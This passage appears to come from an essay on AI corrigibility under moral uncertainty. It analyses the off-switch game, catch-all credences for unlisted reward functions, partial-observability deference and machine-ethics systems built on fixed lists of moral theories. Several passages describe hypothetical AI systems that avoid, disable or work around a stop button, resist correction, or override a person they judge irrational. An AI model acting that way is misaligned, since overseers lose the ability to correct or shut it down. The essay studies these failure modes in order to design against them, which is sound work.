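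The system has the error in a case where the risky action is worth −50 about 5 percent of the time. That is an average loss of 2.5, and nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so whatever she orders, the person expects to lose. Adding a stop button doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. If the designers make the system stop automatically on command, the person can get 0.9 on average, unless the system can find a way around the button. They could reward it for shutting down, but then systems without the error would shut themselves down too. They could also compensate it for exactly what it expects to lose by stopping, but it would still avoid the button for even a tiny benefit.

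Carey concludes that the off-switch result applies in practice only if the system is uncertain about everything that could matter. He thinks that reasoning over all possible values is intractable, much as a person can't list every possible moral theory. He would rather rely on one small piece of verified code than on all of a system's prior beliefs. He also warns that a system that can detect only some kinds of mistake in its model will resist correction when the model contains another kind.

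Later work has mostly supported Carey's worry. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) proves that a value-learning system will shut down whenever an attentive person would want it to, if four conditions hold. The system must be able to work out the person's values from what it observes, control its own shutdown, and know what she knows about the situation, and she must never ask it to stop unnecessarily. A system that can't represent her values fails the first condition. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats that a machine has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what someone wants and knows that she is irrational. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), either an overconfident machine or an irrational person is enough to weaken deference. It adds, following the game's inventors, that a machine that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to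 disable its off switch and learn before deciding.

Neth's objection is more general. Making a machine uncertain about its reward function was meant to free designers from having to write down the correct one. But whether the machine defers depends on its prior probabilities for the possible reward functions, and those are presumably just as hard to get right.

One way around this is to stop deriving deference from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of reward functions directly and proves that they guarantee deference in a version of the off-switch game. This approach resembles Carey's small piece of code, and it could work even if the true reward function is missing. But it protects a person only when she notices that something is wrong and says so.

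### Would a catch-all restore the incentive?

A catch-all could give the machine a reason to defer again, and this takes much less information than the council needed for its decision. Suppose every reward function on the machine's list scores an action at 4, and the person makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time. Without a catch-all, acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, so the machine acts.

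Suppose the machine has a credence of 10 percent in the catch-all, the possibility that none of its reward functions is right, and that under the catch-all the action is equally likely to be worth 30 or −30. The action's average value under the catch-all is 0, so the catch-all would never reverse a choice between acting and doing nothing. But *H* is now 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and *G* is 0.9 × 4 + 1.5 = 5.1. Acting is worth 3.6 and waiting about 4.8, so the machine waits, and it would do so as long as the person's error rate was below about 23 percent. The machine needs only a rough estimate of how much harm it could be doing, whereas the council needed to know which option the unlisted theories supported on balance.

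The incentive to ask weakens as the catch-all's credence falls. At 1 percent, the limit on the person's error rate is only about 3.5 percent, so the same machine would act without asking. Under Bayes's rule, each order that the listed reward functions explain well will tend to lower the catch-all's credence. After many ordinary days, the machine could therefore act without asking on the day when the missing reward function matters, unless its designers set a minimum credence for the catch-all.

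A catch-all and a low β can also have opposite effects on whether a robot obeys. Suppose someone keeps stopping a robot for a reason that none of its reward functions covers. The robot could conclude that its list is missing something, which is a reason to obey her, or that she is choosing almost at random, which is a reason to ignore her. The robot that carried full and empty cups leaned toward the second conclusion about someone who had made no mistakes. A robot that decided whether to stop based on β alone might override the one person who knew what it had missed. The test Milli and colleagues proposed is safer in this respect because it treats a bad fit as a fault in the robot's features.

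If the catch-all has a range of values instead of one number, the guarantee fails for another reason. Neth notes that agents with imprecise probabilities sometimes prefer to avoid free information, so a machine of this kind might not ask at all.

### Nobody to ask

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows something the machine doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise by letting each side see only part of the situation. The machine can always defer to the person without loss if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows.

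Between these extremes, the best policy can be to defer only sometimes. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has code that deletes some files. The person knows which version of the operating system she is running, and the assistant knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. Running new code on the old version crashes the computer, but running old code on the new version does little harm. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

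The council can use this kind of deference when somebody else knows the missing theory. If it let the biologist stop any project she thought was seriously wrong, she would stop the houses, and the council wouldn't have to understand Theory 3. But suppose nobody has thought of Theory 3, and the council gives a neighboring town the power to stop the project. The town knows only Theories 1 and 2 and would allow the houses 60 percent of the time. On Theory 3, deferring to the town is worth 0.6 × −30 = −18, which is better than building (−30) but worse than leaving the land alone (0).

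Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person's decision doesn't depend on the value of the action, waiting for her never beats the better of the machine's other two moves, acting or switching itself off. So a catch-all can give humanity a reason to defer about theories that nobody has thought of, but humanity has no one to defer to.

Later generations are the closest counterpart to the person in the game, because they may know moral theories that we don't. A council that keeps its options open is in a sense deferring to them. But the person in the game is right by definition about what is good for her, whereas later generations could be wrong about ethics, and could even know less than we do. What we do now also affects what they will think. People who grow up in a town without a wetland, for example, may see nothing wrong with its absence. Neth mentions a similar possibility in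 passing, that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences.

This also limits what reward learning can achieve. A robot could learn perfectly what the council members want and obey every order to stop, yet still drain the wetland if none of them had ever considered that species might matter. Deference lets people correct the robot only when at least one of them knows something it doesn't.

### Machines with a list of moral theories

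Some AI researchers have skipped the learning step and written moral theories directly into their systems. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it toward one. A utilitarian theory counted every harm, and a deontological one counted only harms the agent caused.

Because the theories' scores might not be comparable, Ecoffet and Lehman also tried methods based on voting. In one of them, each theory has a fixed number of votes to use over a series of decisions. With a single decision, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row, without knowing how serious the second would be, the result also depended on the number of people.

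They also tried variance voting, and found that an option nobody would choose could change the result. They added a "doomsday" action with a score of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. With five people on the main track and only the two ordinary options, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. When doomsday is also available, it needs a credence of about 89 percent, because the −300 widens the spread of utilitarian scores and the difference between one death and five then counts for less. So these systems depend on a complete and sensible list of options as well as of theories.

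Ecoffet and Lehman assumed that a designer or a survey would fix the credences. They showed that an agent trained with many different credences can adjust to new ones without further training, but a new theory would need its own scores and training. They left to future work how an agent could revise its credences from experience or derive new theories, and hoped that such agents might one day teach people something about ethics.

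More recent systems use a fixed list of theories. Takeshita and colleagues gave their three theories equal weight because surveyed philosophers were divided almost evenly among them. Designers can add more models, but the system can't detect whether any are missing. A theory on the list can also be modeled incompletely. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that their utilitarian model was trained on people's judgments of one person's well-being in each story, although utilitarianism counts everyone affected.

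*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that works with a finite set of theories, which owners, regulators or affected people choose and rank. The planner assesses each possible outcome of a plan in hindsight, checking whether another plan would have had a lower chance of violating one of the theories. It then selects the plan with the least chance of justified regret. In the test case, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could take some from his neighbor Carla's house. If a death scores −10, taking the insulin scores −5 and waiting two hours for a delivery scores −8.4. If utilitarianism were the only theory in the set, the planner would assign no regret to the theft itself. It would also miss any wrong that counts only under a theory outside the set.

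*MoralReason* (2025) trains language models to reason as utilitarians, deontologists or virtue ethicists about 680 ambiguous dilemmas, and aims for them to apply the same reasoning to unfamiliar cases. This training prepares a model for new situations, but not for ones where all three ways of reasoning leave out what matters.

Szabo and Modgil come closest to allowing for an incomplete list of moral theories, because they lower an agent's credence in a theory when the circumstances make that theory unreliable. Their firefighting robot can't predict the long-run effects of saving a store of insulin, so it lowers its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates that option. But the credences still sum to 1 over the listed theories, so lowering one raises the total for the others.

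Because the credences can differ from one option to another, the robot may even act against every theory on its list. Suppose one option scores 10 and 2 on two theories and a second scores 9 and 1, so the first is better on both. If the credences are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first option but 0.5 and 0.5 for the second, the totals are 2.8 and 5, and the robot chooses the second. A council that suspected a missing theory might also go against both of its theories, but because of what it might have missed, whereas the robot does so only because its credences in the listed theories vary between options.

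None of these systems has an entry for an unlisted theory. Their designers could borrow the test from Milli and colleagues. An agent would obey its users for a trial period and check how often some mixture of its theories would have led to the same orders. If many orders fit no mixture, the agent would keep obeying and report that its list was probably incomplete. This could show that the agent lacked a theory its users followed, even if none of them could state it.
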